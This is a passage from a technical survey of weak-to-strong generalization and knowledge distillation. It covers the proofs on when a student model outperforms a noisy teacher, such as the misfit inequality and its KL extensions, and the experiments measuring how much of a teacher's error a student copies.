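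If the teacher is wrong more often than right on a recognisable kind of pair, and its gaps are no wider when it is right, no loss in this group can help. Suppose it errs on 90% of such pairs, always by the same gap $m$. The student's gap then settles at $-0.8m$ with MarginMSE and at $-1$ with the hinge loss, and it is also negative with the cross-entropy and KL losses. The symmetric losses fail too, because the factor $1-2r$ is now negative, so the student with the lowest noisy risk is the one that is most often wrong. *Variation-Bounded Loss for Noise-Tolerant Learning* (2025) gives guarantees for losses that are only nearly symmetric, under noise that depends on the input, but it still requires the right label to be the most common one for every input.

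Nishimori and colleagues give the example of an annotator who always prefers one company's newer model to its older one, whatever the quality of the replies. This annotator is wrong every time the older model's reply is better, but their theorem requires an error rate below one half. They leave mistakes that depend on the input to future research.

A student can still get such pairs right if it doesn't distinguish them from the rest. Suppose 15% of pairs depend on synonyms, and the teacher is wrong on 90% of those and 10% of the others, with gaps of the same size throughout. A student that can distinguish the two kinds learns the wrong order for the synonym pairs. If it has to treat all pairs alike, the labels are wrong 22% of the time overall, and it learns the right order for all of them under every loss in the table.

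## Proofs about when a student outperforms its weak teacher

The noise proofs in the previous section assume that the teacher's mistakes are random. A second group of proofs allows any kind of mistake but limits what the student can represent. The student cannot copy mistakes it cannot represent, and under some conditions this makes it more accurate than its teacher.

### The misfit inequality

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur made this idea exact in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024). Their student is a frozen pretrained network that turns each input into a list of features, followed by a final layer that training adjusts. For a given input, let $w$ be the teacher's output, $s$ the trained student's output and $g$ the correct output, and let $E$ denote the average over all inputs.

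The theorem makes three assumptions. The functions the student can learn form a convex set, which means that any weighted average of two of them also belongs to the set. The truth belongs to the set as well, a condition called realizability. Finally, training finds the function in the set with the smallest squared distance from the teacher. Then

$$E(s-g)^2 \;\le\; E(w-g)^2 - E(s-w)^2.$$

The last term is the misfit. If the teacher's error is 0.30 and the misfit is 0.12, the student's error is at most 0.18.

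The proof is geometric. Think of each function as a point, with the teacher outside the set and the student at the nearest point inside it, which mathematicians call the projection. Expanding the square gives

$$E(w-g)^2 = E(w-s)^2 + E(s-g)^2 + 2E\big[(w-s)(s-g)\big].$$

The inequality follows if the last term is not negative. Because the set is convex, every point on the straight line from $s$ to $g$ is a function the student could have learned. If the last term were negative, a small step from $s$ towards $g$ would bring the student closer to the teacher, so $s$ would not be the nearest point. The last term is therefore not negative, which means that the angle at the student in the triangle formed by the three points is at least 90 degrees.

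For example, suppose two equally common inputs have the same features, so the student must give them the same output. The true value is 0.5 for both, but the teacher's labels are 1.1 and 0.3. The student learns to output their average, 0.7. The teacher's mean squared error is 0.20, the student's is 0.04, and the misfit between them is 0.16. Averaging removes the part of the teacher's error that differs between the inputs and keeps the part they share, an overshoot of 0.2.

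A student that could tell the inputs apart would have learned 1.1 and 0.3, so its misfit would be zero and the theorem would guarantee only that it is no worse than its teacher. The theorem's guarantee is therefore most useful for a student whose features represent the truth well and the teacher's mistakes poorly, rather than one that can learn anything. Charikar and colleagues found that when pretraining data were scarce, a less expressive network learned the better features and so should count as the strong model.

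Researchers can measure the misfit without any true labels, but it is not a reliable estimate of the gain. The misfit is also large when the student cannot represent the truth or stops training early. A second theorem allows for imperfect conditions but adds error terms. One is proportional to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the error of the best function the student could learn. If $\varepsilon$ is only 0.01, its square root is 0.1, nearly as large as the misfit of 0.12 in the first example. The others shrink with the fourth root of the number of labels, so making them ten times smaller takes 10,000 times as many labels.

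A linear final layer on frozen features satisfies the convexity assumption under squared loss. A fully fine-tuned network generally does not, because the average of two networks' outputs is rarely a function that a third network of the same size can compute. A network large enough to represent every function would satisfy the assumption, but it could also fit every mistake of the teacher and would have no misfit.

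### Less error, worse ranking

MarginMSE is a squared error, so the theorem also covers a ranker that trains a linear layer with it, provided that the true gaps have definite sizes. But the guarantee is about those sizes, and a search engine needs the right order.

The teacher orders seven of the previous section's ten look-alike pairs correctly, with a gap of 1, and three wrongly, with a gap of 6. A student trained with MarginMSE gives all ten a gap of −1.1. If the true gap is 1 for every pair, the teacher's squared error is 14.7 and the misfit is 10.29. The student's error is the difference, 4.41, as the theorem predicts. The student therefore orders none of the pairs correctly, even though its error is lower than the teacher's. A student trained with the hinge loss would order all ten correctly, but the misfit theorems don't apply to that loss.

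### Why the student comes first in the divergence

Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extend the inequality to classification. They use Bregman divergences, a family of measures built from a convex function $\psi$. The divergence is the height of $\psi$ at $a$ above the tangent drawn at $b$:

$$D(a,b) = \psi(a) - \psi(b) - \psi'(b)(a-b).$$

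Choosing $\psi(a)=a^2$ gives squared error, and $\psi(p)=p\log p+(1-p)\log(1-p)$ gives the KL divergence between two yes-or-no probabilities. Cross-entropy on the true labels differs from this KL divergence only by a constant, so the results also apply to cross-entropy.

The expansion of the square has a counterpart for KL. Let $w$, $s$ and $g$ now be probabilities, and write $\operatorname{logit}(p)=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Averaged over inputs,

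$$\mathrm{KL}(g\,\|\,w) = \mathrm{KL}(g\,\|\,s) + \mathrm{KL}(s\,\|\,w) + (g-s)\big(\operatorname{logit}(s)-\operatorname{logit}(w)\big).$$

The last term is the rate at which $\mathrm{KL}(s\,\|\,w)$ changes when the student's probabilities start to move towards the truth. If training has minimised $\mathrm{KL}(s\,\|\,w)$ over a convex set that contains the truth, this rate cannot be negative, and so

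$$\mathrm{KL}(g\,\|\,s) \le \mathrm{KL}(g\,\|\,w) - \mathrm{KL}(s\,\|\,w).$$

The argument works only for reverse KL, the divergence with the student's output first. Standard training minimises forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(w\,\|\,s)$, which changes at a different rate and does not determine the sign of the last term.

Reverse KL isn't always the better loss. Suppose again that a student must give two inputs the same probability, and the teacher gives them 0.99 and 0.5. Reverse KL averages the logits, which gives 0.91, while forward KL averages the probabilities, which gives 0.745. The table shows each model's error (its KL divergence from the truth) for two possible truths.

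| True probability for both inputs | Teacher | Student, reverse KL | Student, forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.14 |

The reverse-KL student improves on the teacher by 0.26 in both rows, which is exactly its misfit. The forward-KL student has a misfit of 0.19 but gains only 0.07 in the first row, so it violates the inequality there. In the second row, where the teacher's confident answer is wrong, the forward-KL student gains 0.67 and is far more accurate than the reverse-KL student. The guarantee for reverse KL sets a minimum gain, which a student trained with another loss may well exceed.

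### What replaces convexity

Ordinary classifiers violate the convexity assumption even when their features are frozen, because the average of two classifiers is not always a classifier of the same kind. Each classifier computes a logit as a weighted sum of features and converts it to a probability with the sigmoid function $\sigma$. With one feature $x$, the average of $\sigma(x)$ and the constant 0.5 ranges from 0.25 to 0.75, but a single classifier either gives a constant probability or covers the whole range from 0 to 1.

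Mulgund and Pabbaraju get around this by training $k$ classifiers on the same features and mixing their probabilities with learned weights. The inequality then holds up to an extra error of order $1/\sqrt{k}$, or $\sqrt{c/k}$ with $c$ classes. The theorem still assumes realizability and predicted probabilities that don't come too close to 0 or 1, which a penalty on large weights can ensure. The training objective is no longer convex in the weights, so in practice gradient descent may miss the best mixture.

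In their tests on text and images with 100 classifiers, the misfit was consistently larger than the gain. They attribute much of the difference to a failure of realizability, since even students trained on true labels had noticeable error. When they used the best such student's predictions in place of the true labels, gain and misfit agreed more closely.

Forward KL has a guarantee of its own. The logits of an ordinary classifier do form a convex set, and applying the same theorem to logits instead of probabilities gives

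$$\mathrm{KL}(s\,\|\,g) \le \mathrm{KL}(w\,\|\,g) - \mathrm{KL}(w\,\|\,s).$$

This result covers standard training of a single classifier on frozen features, without any mixture. But its error measure takes the truth as its second argument, so the error is infinite whenever the true answer is certain and the model gives any probability to another answer. The result is therefore useful only for questions whose true answer is itself a probability.

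*Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) independently proves the inequality for reverse KL. The paper presents this as an advantage of reverse KL when training adjusts only the last linear layer, but that claim is too broad. The proof assumes a convex set of probability functions, and a linear layer followed by $\sigma$ doesn't produce a convex set. The finite-data version is more encouraging than the one for squared loss, because its sampling terms shrink as the inverse square root of the number of labels. Yao, Yang and colleagues also argue informally that reverse KL concentrates on the answers the teacher is confident about and ignores the teacher's unreliable small probabilities, though they concede that this could amplify extreme noise.

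### A ceiling on the gain

Misfit also limits how much a student can gain. For squared error, the limit follows from the triangle inequality, because the square roots of the teacher's error, the student's error and the misfit behave like distances. If the teacher's error is 0.30 and the misfit is 0.12, the student's error must be at least $(\sqrt{0.30}-\sqrt{0.12})^2 = 0.04$. It can be as high as $(\sqrt{0.30}+\sqrt{0.12})^2 = 0.80$ without convexity and realizability, but at most 0.18 with them.

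Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove a similar two-sided bound for KL. The student's error differs from the teacher's by at most a constant times the square root of their disagreement. The bound requires only that the models never give any answer a probability of zero, so it applies to a fully fine-tuned network. Training reduces the disagreement, so it also lowers the maximum amount by which the student can outperform the teacher. A related bound on calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, implies that a student that closely imitates a badly calibrated teacher will also be badly calibrated.

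### Averaging over possible teachers

Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, drop both convexity and realizability. They treat the teacher as one of many that could have emerged from training, since a different sample of data would have produced a somewhat different model. Given the finished student, some of these teachers are more likely than others to have taught it. The average of their predictions, weighted by that likelihood, is the posterior mean teacher, $\bar w$. For squared loss, the result is

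$$E(s-g)^2 \le E(w-g)^2 - E(s-w)^2 + 2\sqrt{E(s-g)^2}\,\sqrt{E(s-\bar w)^2},$$

where $E$ now also averages over the randomness of training. The proof for squared loss can start from the same expansion as before, but it limits the size of the last term instead of determining its sign.

If the student matches $\bar w$, the extra term vanishes and the expected gain equals the misfit. Such a student avoids the errors that arose by chance in one teacher's training but keeps the errors that all the likely teachers share. A fixed formula such as BM25 has no chance errors from training. Its posterior mean is the formula itself, so the bound reduces to the triangle inequality, which doesn't guarantee any gain.

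The bound holds for a fully fine-tuned network, but we usually can't compute $\bar w$ to check whether the extra term is small. As a rough substitute for $\bar w$, Xu and colleagues trained several teachers on separate portions of the data and averaged their predictions. Students that learned from the average had a lower test loss than students with a single teacher.

They also give an example in which the extra term provably vanishes. The teacher is a linear model with random weights, and the student is a much wider model that sees fewer inputs than the teacher has weights. As the models grow, the misfit approaches $B(1-\gamma)$, where $B$ is the variance of each teacher weight and $\gamma$ is the number of inputs divided by the number of weights. With $\gamma = 0.6$, the student improves on its teacher by $0.4B$. However, the fixed part of the teacher's weights stays bounded in total size,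 while the random part grows with the number of weights. In the limit, the teacher's predictions are almost entirely random, so it isn't surprising that a student gains by reproducing less of them.

For classification, Xu and colleagues also analyse reverse cross-entropy, which is reverse KL without the term for the student's uncertainty. This loss is linear in the student's probability, so a student free to choose any output moves all the way to 0 or 1, depending on the sign of the teacher's average logit. Xu and colleagues prove that in a two-class problem, pulling both labels towards 0.5 by the same factor doesn't change the best student. This helps when the teacher is usually right but underconfident. But if the teacher gives the two classes similar probabilities because the answer really is uncertain, the student becomes overconfident.

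### Correcting the teacher's regularisation

A student can also outperform its teacher because its training suits the task better. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) proves this for ridge regression, which fits a linear model by minimising squared error plus a penalty on large weights. The penalty is a form of regularisation, which keeps a model from fitting noise.

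In a simplified case, a student can outperform its teacher by shrinking the teacher's weights toward zero. Suppose the true weights vary around zero with a variance of 1, and the teacher's estimates add random errors with a variance of 0.5. A student that shrinks every weight to two thirds of the teacher's has a mean squared error of $(1/3)^2 \times 1 + (2/3)^2 \times 0.5 = 0.33$ per weight, compared with 0.5 for the teacher. If the teacher had already shrunk its weights by the right amount, shrinking them again would increase the error.

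Moniri and Hassani find a sharp boundary between these cases. The best penalty for the teacher is the noise variance times the number of features, divided by the number of training examples. With 500 features, 2,000 examples and a noise variance of 1, it is 0.25. If the teacher used that penalty or a larger one, a student trained by ordinary ridge regression never outperforms the teacher. If the teacher used a smaller penalty and the student has more examples than features, the student outperforms the teacher with any small enough positive penalty. A student with fewer examples than features needs a penalty within a certain range, and in some cases no penalty works.

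The second theorem lets the student penalise some directions less than others, as if pretraining had already identified the features that matter. If the favoured direction is close enough to the true one, the student can outperform even a teacher with the best possible penalty. Both theorems assume Gaussian inputs, a linear true function and models that train only linear weights, so they don't cover full fine-tuning. The teacher and student use the same squared loss, and the gain comes entirely from the penalty.

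The third theorem is about two-layer networks whose features do change during training. The target function combines an easy pattern specific to the task with a hard pattern common to many tasks. After one gradient step, the teacher has learned only the easy pattern. The student has already learned the hard pattern in pretraining, and one step on the teacher's labels adds the easy pattern without erasing the hard one. This is closer to full fine-tuning, but real training takes thousands of steps. Moniri and Hassani warn that too much training on the teacher's labels could erase the hard pattern from the student. The theorem also proves only that the student's weights align with both patterns, which is weaker than proving a lower test error.

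### Learning from nearly random labels

*Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (Wu and Sahai, 2025) studies a teacher whose labels become almost as unreliable as coin flips as the problem grows. The student's accuracy still approaches 100% under some conditions, but under the others it approaches the level of random guessing.

Benign overfitting happens when a model with more weights than training examples fits every training label, including the wrong ones, and still predicts well on new inputs. This can happen if the model fits the wrong labels through small adjustments to the weights on a great many unimportant features, because the effects of those adjustments nearly cancel out on a new input. The important feature's effect doesn't cancel out, because it has a consistent relationship with the labels.

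A simple calculation shows why weak labels can be enough. If labels agree with the important feature 51% of the time, their correlation with it is 0.02. With 10,000 independent labels, the typical random error in that correlation is 0.01, so the correlation is twice the error. With 100,000 labels, it is more than six times the error. The calculation fails if the teacher's mistakes follow another feature that is equally prominent to the student, because that feature will also correlate consistently with the labels.

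Wu and Sahai's proof applies to linear classifiers with Gaussian features, a few of which vary much more than the rest. It also assumes that the student's high-variance features suit the task better than the teacher's. A pretrained language model may have such features, but the theorem doesn't show that it does, and full fine-tuning would change the features during training.

### Pretraining as a head start

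Several of these results assume good pretrained features. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) study what happens without them in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. In their model, the true answer depends only on the input's position along a single direction, in a way that linear and quadratic trends don't reveal. A student that starts from random weights cannot find this direction when the number of examples is proportional to the input's dimension, even if every label is correct.

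In this proof, a method that finds the direction in which unlabelled data vary most stands in for pretraining. If that direction is close enough to the true one, the student starts in a region where gradient descent on the weak labels moves it towards the true direction. The teacher's bias and the size of the training steps limit how close it gets. For three common types of response function, the proof guarantees this region only within 0.6 to 6.1 degrees of the true direction, but in simulations it extended to about 50 degrees.

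The theorem bounds the student's distance from the truth but doesn't show that the teacher is farther away. The student in this model also has the same form as the teacher, so it could match the teacher exactly and leave no misfit. In simulations with a good starting point, the student quickly overtook the teacher, but its error slowly rose back towards the teacher's as training continued, so any gain of this kind depends on stopping early.

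Yao, Wang and colleagues then tested 154 saved versions of the language model Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B from different stages of pretraining. The task was judging chat replies, and the labels came from smaller models in the same families. The earliest Pythia versions failed to outperform their teacher, while later ones outperformed it before levelling off. The researchers trained only a linear layer on each student's frozen features, so the experiment supports the role of pretraining but did not test full fine-tuning.

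### When the student copies the teacher

Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2025), in *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, reach a more pessimistic conclusion about training directly on weak labels. They model a strong language model as a mixture of concepts, such as the different personas it can adopt. The weak teacher demonstrates the right concept, but badly. In one of their examples, Falcon 7B answers questions in the style of a pirate. Asked who played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*, it gets the style right but names John Wayne instead of Paul Newman.

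Each concept is a linear function in their analysis, and the student learns by squared error with a pull of strength $\eta$ towards its pretrained average. If the squared biases of the teacher and the pretrained average are $b_w^2$ and $b_p^2$, the student's expected error is at least

$$\frac{b_w^2 + \eta^2 b_p^2}{(1+\eta)^2}$$

plus a further term that is never negative. More data doesn't reduce this bound. When $\eta$ is zero, the bound equals the teacher's squared bias, so the student cannot do better than its teacher. If the teacher's mistakes are only random noise, the student can reach the truth with $\eta = 0$, although it needs more labels than it would with clean ones.

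Under the bound, a student can't be perfect, but it can sometimes be better than its teacher. Consider an example in which each function is described by its weights. The target concept is $(1,0,0)$, the model's only other concept is $(0,1,0)$, and the teacher is $(0.8,0,0.6)$, at a squared distance of 0.40 from the target. With equal shares of both concepts, the pretrained average is $(0.5,0.5,0)$, at a squared distance of 0.50. A student pulled towards this average with $\eta=0.5$ learns $(0.70,0.17,0.40)$, and its squared distance is 0.28 because the two biases point in different directions and partly cancel.

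This negative result is compatible with the misfit inequality. Somerstep and colleagues' student can learn any linear function, including the teacher's, so without the pull it has no misfit. They remedy this by restricting the student to mixtures of concepts it has already learned. In the same example, the closest such mixture to the teacher is $(0.9,0.1,0)$. The misfit is 0.38 and the squared distance from the target falls to 0.02, exactly as the inequality predicts.

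In practice, the strong model sees some weakly labelled examples in its prompt and writes new answers, which replace the weak labels. Given other pirate answers as examples, GPT-3.5 kept the style and named Paul Newman. The proof that this helps assumes linear, unrelated concepts and a model that treats the examples as independent, which the paper calls a strong assumption. A fully fine-tuned language model doesn't meet these conditions either, so the theorem cannot show that such a model will copy its teacher. It does show that strong pretrained knowledge is not enough if training can overwrite it.

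*Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* studies a case where the truth depends on a hidden factor that both the teacher and the student lack. The truth, teacher and student are all small two-layer networks, but every unit of the true network also responds to the hidden factor. Because the teacher's labels don't contain this factor, strengthening it changes neither the student's path through training nor its final disagreement with the teacher. The student's error on the truth, however, rises as the factor gets stronger.

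With squared errors halved, as is usual in this kind of analysis, the difference between the student's true error and its disagreement with the teacher is

$$\tfrac12E(g-s)^2-\tfrac12E(w-s)^2=\tfrac12E(g-w)^2 + E\big[(g-w)(w-s)\big].$$

If the student imitates the teacher perfectly, the last term is zero and the student has the same error as the teacher. In the numerical tests, the difference was about 0.27 at the strongest setting, where the true network had 12 units, and it barely changed with the size of the student.

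The student in this proof learns its own features, but its output layer is fixed, so the proof doesn't cover full fine-tuning. It also assumes unlimited new data and simplifies how the units interact. The student has learned nothing about the hidden factor before training starts, whereas Moniri and Hassani's pretrained student has already learned the pattern its teacher missed.

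## Measurements of how teacher errors pass to the student

Two networks that learn the same task make many of the same mistakes even if neither has seen the other's outputs, because some inputs are hard for both. Counting the mistakes a student shares with its teacher therefore isn't enough to tell how many it copied. To separate copied mistakes from those the networks would have shared anyway, Mason-Williams and colleagues trained 4,189 networks on images, sound and text in a study first posted in October 2025 and revised in 2026.

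In most of their experiments, the student has the same design as the teacher and starts from the same random weights, so it could in principle reproduce the teacher exactly. With $y$ for the true label and $w$ and $s$ for the teacher's and student's probabilities, its loss is

$$(1-\alpha)\,\text{cross-entropy}(y, s) + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(w\,\|\,s).$$

The student thus learns from both the true labels and the teacher, and $\alpha$ (0.1, 0.5 or 0.9) sets the teacher's share.

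### Two controls

One control is a network that starts from the teacher's initial weights and trains only on the true labels, with the data in a different order. It measures how often two such networks agree without distillation. The other control keeps the distillation loss but replaces the teacher with a uniform distribution over the classes. This "teacher" contains no information, so if it improves a student, the improvement comes from softening the labels. Mason-Williams and colleagues show that this control is equivalent to label smoothing, a standard way to keep a classifier from becoming overconfident. An earlier workshop paper, *Knowledge Distillation* (Mason-Williams, 2024), used uniform and random-noise teachers and concluded that shared knowledge could not adequately explain the accuracy gains.

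The increases below in the student's agreement with the teacher's right or wrong answers are relative to the best control. Mason-Williams and colleagues count a transfer as real only if the student is significantly closer to the teacher than both controls are on most of the similarity measures.

### The more accurate teacher passed on more mistakes

On TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, the first set of teachers correctly classified 99.98% of the training images and about 61% of the test images. Distillation hardly changed the students. Even at $\alpha = 0.9$, their agreement with the teacher's wrong answers rose by about 0.2 percentage points.

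A second set of teachers learned from randomly distorted copies of the images (augmentation). They fitted the training labels less closely (84% correct) but were more accurate on the test images (about 64%). Agreement on their wrong answers rose by about 12 points, while the overall agreement rates imply that agreement on their right answers rose by at most 3 points.

The likely reason is that the students learned from the same images as their teachers. On those images, the first teachers' outputs were almost identical to the true labels. These teachers made mistakes only on new images, so the students were not trained on them. The augmented teachers misclassified about one training image in six, and the students were trained on those mistakes. A weak teacher usually labels new inputs, where even the first TinyImageNet teachers were wrong 39% of the time, so the 0.2-point result can't be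 assumed to hold for that use.

The same pattern appeared with photographs of house numbers, where the teacher with the highest training loss passed on the most mistakes, though that comparison involved only three teachers. The effect was also clear on recordings of spoken commands, and it was largest for a small language model that predicts the next character in Shakespeare's plays. Agreement with the teacher rose by up to 10 points on its wrong answers and by just over 2 on its right ones.

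Mason-Williams and colleagues also planted a mistake by replacing "the" with "tha" throughout a teacher's training text. They then gave the models prompts that ended in "th". The teacher completed 454 of them as "tha" and 285 as "the". A control student trained without this teacher wrote "tha" about 106 times and "the" 665 times. A student trained with the teacher at $\alpha = 0.9$ wrote "tha" 436 times and "the" 344 times. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the student wrote "tha" no more often than the control did.

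### When true labels outweigh the teacher

The value of $\alpha$ matters so much because it helps set the probabilities at which training stops. For a wrong class $k$, the gradient of the loss on the student's score is $s_k - \alpha w_k$, so training stops when the student gives that class a probability of $\alpha w_k$. For the right class, training stops at a probability of $(1-\alpha) + \alpha w_k$.

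Suppose the teacher gives a wrong class a probability of 0.7 and the right class 0.3. At $\alpha = 0.9$, a student that can fit this input freely ends up at 0.63 and 0.37, so it copies the mistake. At $\alpha = 0.5$, it ends up at 0.35 and 0.65 and answers correctly. In general, the mistake survives if

$$\alpha\,(1 + w_{\text{wrong}} - w_{\text{right}}) > 1.$$

When $\alpha$ is above 0.5, the student copies any mistake the teacher makes with full confidence. If there are no true labels, $\alpha$ is 1 and the student copies every mistake it is able to fit.

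Mason-Williams and colleagues present the gradient as a mechanism consistent with their results, but don't claim it proves the asymmetry is unavoidable. By itself, the gradient explains only why the student copies the teacher's mistakes. It also moves the student towards the teacher's correct answers, but the control already learns those from the true labels, so the teacher can add little. Part of the asymmetry may therefore arise because the student also trains on true labels.

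The experiments don't show which loss leads the student to copy the fewest mistakes, because nearly all of them used forward KL. A variant that matched the networks' internal layers by squared error also raised the student's agreement with the teacher more on wrong answers than on right ones, but the study did not test hinge loss, MarginMSE or reverse KL.

### Student size and temperature

Larger students copied more of the teacher's mistakes. On the Shakespeare text, the researchers varied the student's width from 10% to 100% of the teacher's. At $\alpha = 0.9$, the rise in agreement on right answers was about 2.4 times as large at full width as at 10%, while the rise on wrong answers was more than 5 times as large. In the narrowest students, the two rises were similar. This fits the idea that a student copies only the mistakes it can represent, and it suggests that a student larger than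 its teacher could copy still more, though the experiment didn't test one.

Raising the temperature reduced every kind of copying. The table shows the largest rises for a student half as wide as its teacher, along with the student's best accuracy at each temperature.

| Temperature | Rise on wrong answers | Rise on right answers | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.3 points | 1.9 points | 57.5% |
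| 2 | 3.8 points | 0.9 points | 57.2% |
| 4 | 2.2 points | 0.1 points | 57.0% |

A temperature of 4 removed about two thirds of the copied mistakes but also nearly all the useful agreement with the teacher, so it did not make the student more accurate.

### Copied mistakes and accuracy

Several of the students that copied mistakes disproportionately were still more accurate than their teachers. The table gives test accuracy (%) for the first teacher in each experiment, using the best of the three values of $\alpha$ for distillation and for the uniform control.

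| Experiment | Teacher | Student without teacher | Distilled student | Uniform control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet, first teacher | 60.5 | 60.5 | 60.5 | 60.7 |
| TinyImageNet, augmented teacher | 63.9 | 64.0 | 64.4 | 65.7 |
| House numbers | 95.2 | 95.2 | 95.4 | 95.7 |
| Shakespeare, same size | 57.3 | 57.4 | 58.3 | 57.8 |
| Shakespeare, student half as wide | 57.3 | 57.1 | 57.5 | 57.1 |
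| TinyImageNet, smaller student | 60.5 | 50.3 | 50.4 | 51.2 |
| ImageNet, smaller student | 80.9 | 68.0 | 70.3 | 68.4 |

Only the two much smaller image networks were less accurate than their teachers, and they were also less accurate without distillation. The uniform control was best in four of the seven rows and on both sound datasets. In those cases, softening the labels helped more than anything the teacher added. But the uniform control needs a suitable $\alpha$, and on TinyImageNet with augmentation its accuracy fell to 40% at $\alpha = 0.9$. In the Shakespeare and ImageNet experiments, a real teacher produced larger gains than the uniform control.

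A student can copy more mistakes without losing accuracy because many of the copied mistakes replace other mistakes. The figures for the augmented TinyImageNet teacher at $\alpha = 0.9$ give a rough estimate, with the independently trained network as the control. Per 1,000 test images, the distilled student shares about 43 more of the teacher's wrong answers than the control does. About 28 of these replace a different wrong answer, and 15 replace a right one. The student also gains about 17 right answers that it shares with the teacher, so its accuracy rises slightly. When a question has only two possible answers, such as which of two documents is better, each additional shared mistake replaces a right answer because there is no other wrong answer to replace.

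None of these students was larger than its teacher, and every student's training data included true labels. So although the study demonstrates asymmetric copying, it doesn't show that a stronger student ends up less accurate than a weak teacher.

*How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* comes closer to testing that. Two of its student networks outperformed the weakest teacher when trained without a teacher, and training with that teacher still improved both. For the better student, the probability of scoring a random top-quark jet above a random background jet rose from 0.98622 to 0.98643, compared with 0.98571 for the teacher. These students also learned from true labels, with a weight of 0.3. The paper attributes such gains to the true labels and to a smoothing effect of the teacher's soft labels.

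Average accuracy can also hide harm to small groups. In *Teacher's pet*, Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2021) found that distillation could improve an image classifier's overall accuracy while making it worse on classes with few examples. They traced the harm to teacher errors that the student copied and amplified. When they reduced the teacher's influence on the groups where it was less reliable, accuracy on those groups improved and the overall gain remained.

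### When exaggerating the teacher helps

Nagarajan and colleagues mostly trained their students on the teacher's probabilities, without true labels. The students exaggerated the teacher's confidence, which the researchers linked to gradient descent's tendency to learn strong patterns first. To see when the exaggeration helps, they took CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and changed 20% of its labels to random wrong classes.

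A teacher trained on these labels reached 69.8% accuracy on the test images, and a student of the same design reached 72.7%. A smaller network reached 64.9% without the teacher and 69.2% with it. Random wrong labels have no strong pattern, so a network fits them late and only weakly. The teacher had low confidence in the wrong labels, and the student had even less, so each round of training removed some of the noise.

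Distillation was less useful when the teacher hadn't fitted its own training labels. In one experiment, Nagarajan and colleagues trained a teacher to fit only half of CIFAR-100 and then distilled it on the whole set, which made the student worse. Switching the student to the true labels partway through training helped, but the same switch was harmful when the teacher had fitted every label.

Results on text were similar. On film reviews, where the teacher had fitted all its training labels, the accuracy of a student of the same design rose from 90.4% to 91.0%. On duplicate-question recognition, where the teacher had fitted only 85%, accuracy fell from 83.5% to 82.5%. One exception to the rule was a small network on TinyImageNet, which gained half a point from a teacher of its own design that had fitted only 89% of its labels. Nagarajan and colleagues acknowledge that the dataset's complexity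 also matters.

A student that learns mainly the strong patterns in its teacher's labels filters out noise only if the noise is a weak pattern. In BM25's labels, word matching is the strong pattern, and there is at most weak evidence that a document is relevant when it doesn't share the query's words. A student that exaggerates the teacher's bias would probably keep the bias toward matching words and lose some of that evidence.

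### A poor classifier that is a good teacher

A large network that fits every wrong label in its training data tends to make similar mistakes on new inputs. If 20% of the cats in the training set carry the label "dog", the network may call up to 20% of new cats dogs. In *Knowledge Distillation* (2022), Kaplun, Malach and colleagues call such a model a sampler, because its answers resemble random draws from the noisy labels. The simplest example is a classifier that gives each input the label of the most similar training example, even when that label is wrong.

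A teacher that samples its labels is a poor classifier because it reproduces the label noise instead of choosing the most common label. It can still be a good teacher if its mistakes are scattered among similar inputs. The mistakes then act as random noise, and a student with enough new examples learns to choose the most common label.

Kaplun and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, with 20% of the training labels wrong. Each class had its own typical wrong label, as in the cat and dog example. The students learned from the teachers' labels on a separate set of about five million similar images.

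| Model | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| One teacher | 81.3% |
| Majority vote of ten teachers | 87.8% |
| Student of one teacher | 86.8% |
| Student of ten teachers, one chosen at random for each image | 90.0% |
| Student of the majority vote of ten teachers | 90.2% |

A single teacher's mistakes partly average out because the student sees so many images. Using several teachers helps more because they make mistakes on different images. Labeling each image with one randomly chosen teacher works almost as well as having the teachers vote, and takes a tenth of the computing per label.

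The proof behind these results assumes that the right label is the most common one for every kind of input, that the student can represent the correct rule, and that it has enough new data that it cannot simply fit each label. A student that memorised a small set of noisy labels would become another sampler. To guarantee that a student trained on majority votes reaches 5% error when 20% of labels are wrong, the theorem requires about 240 teachers trained on separate data. The experiment used only ten teachers, with overlapping data, though its students' error was about 10%.

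### Errors that average out and errors that accumulate

Menon, Rawat and colleagues (2021), in *A Statistical Perspective on Distillation*, derive a bound that separates the two effects. Let $\hat R$ be a student's average loss on the teacher's labels for $N$ inputs, $R$ its expected loss on the truth, and $g$ the true probabilities of the classes. Then

$$E(\hat R - R)^2 \le \frac{V}{N} + c\,\big(E\|w-g\|\big)^2,$$

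where $V$ is the variance of the loss from one input to another and $c$ is a constant. More data shrinks the first term. The second depends on how far the teacher's probabilities are from the true ones, and no amount of data reduces it.

A teacher's accuracy doesn't fully predict how well its student will perform. Menon and colleagues trained CIFAR-100 teachers with 8 to 56 layers and distilled each into an 8-layer student. Deeper teachers were more accurate, but beyond 14 layers their probabilities became less reliable. The 14-layer teacher produced the best student.

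At first sight, this contradicts the result about samplers, whose outputs can be far from the true probabilities. The explanation is that the bound measures the size of each error before averaging, so errors in opposite directions cannot cancel. The exact difference between the expected loss on the teacher's labels and the loss on the truth is

$$E\big[(w-g)\cdot \ell(s)\big],$$

where $\ell(s)$ lists the student's loss for each possible label. Suppose the probability that a cat carries the label "cat" is 0.8. A sampler answers "cat" with probability 1 for 80% of cats, which is 0.2 too high, and with probability 0 for the rest, which is 0.8 too low. Since $0.8 \times 0.2 - 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0$, the errors cancel completely if the student treats all cats alike.

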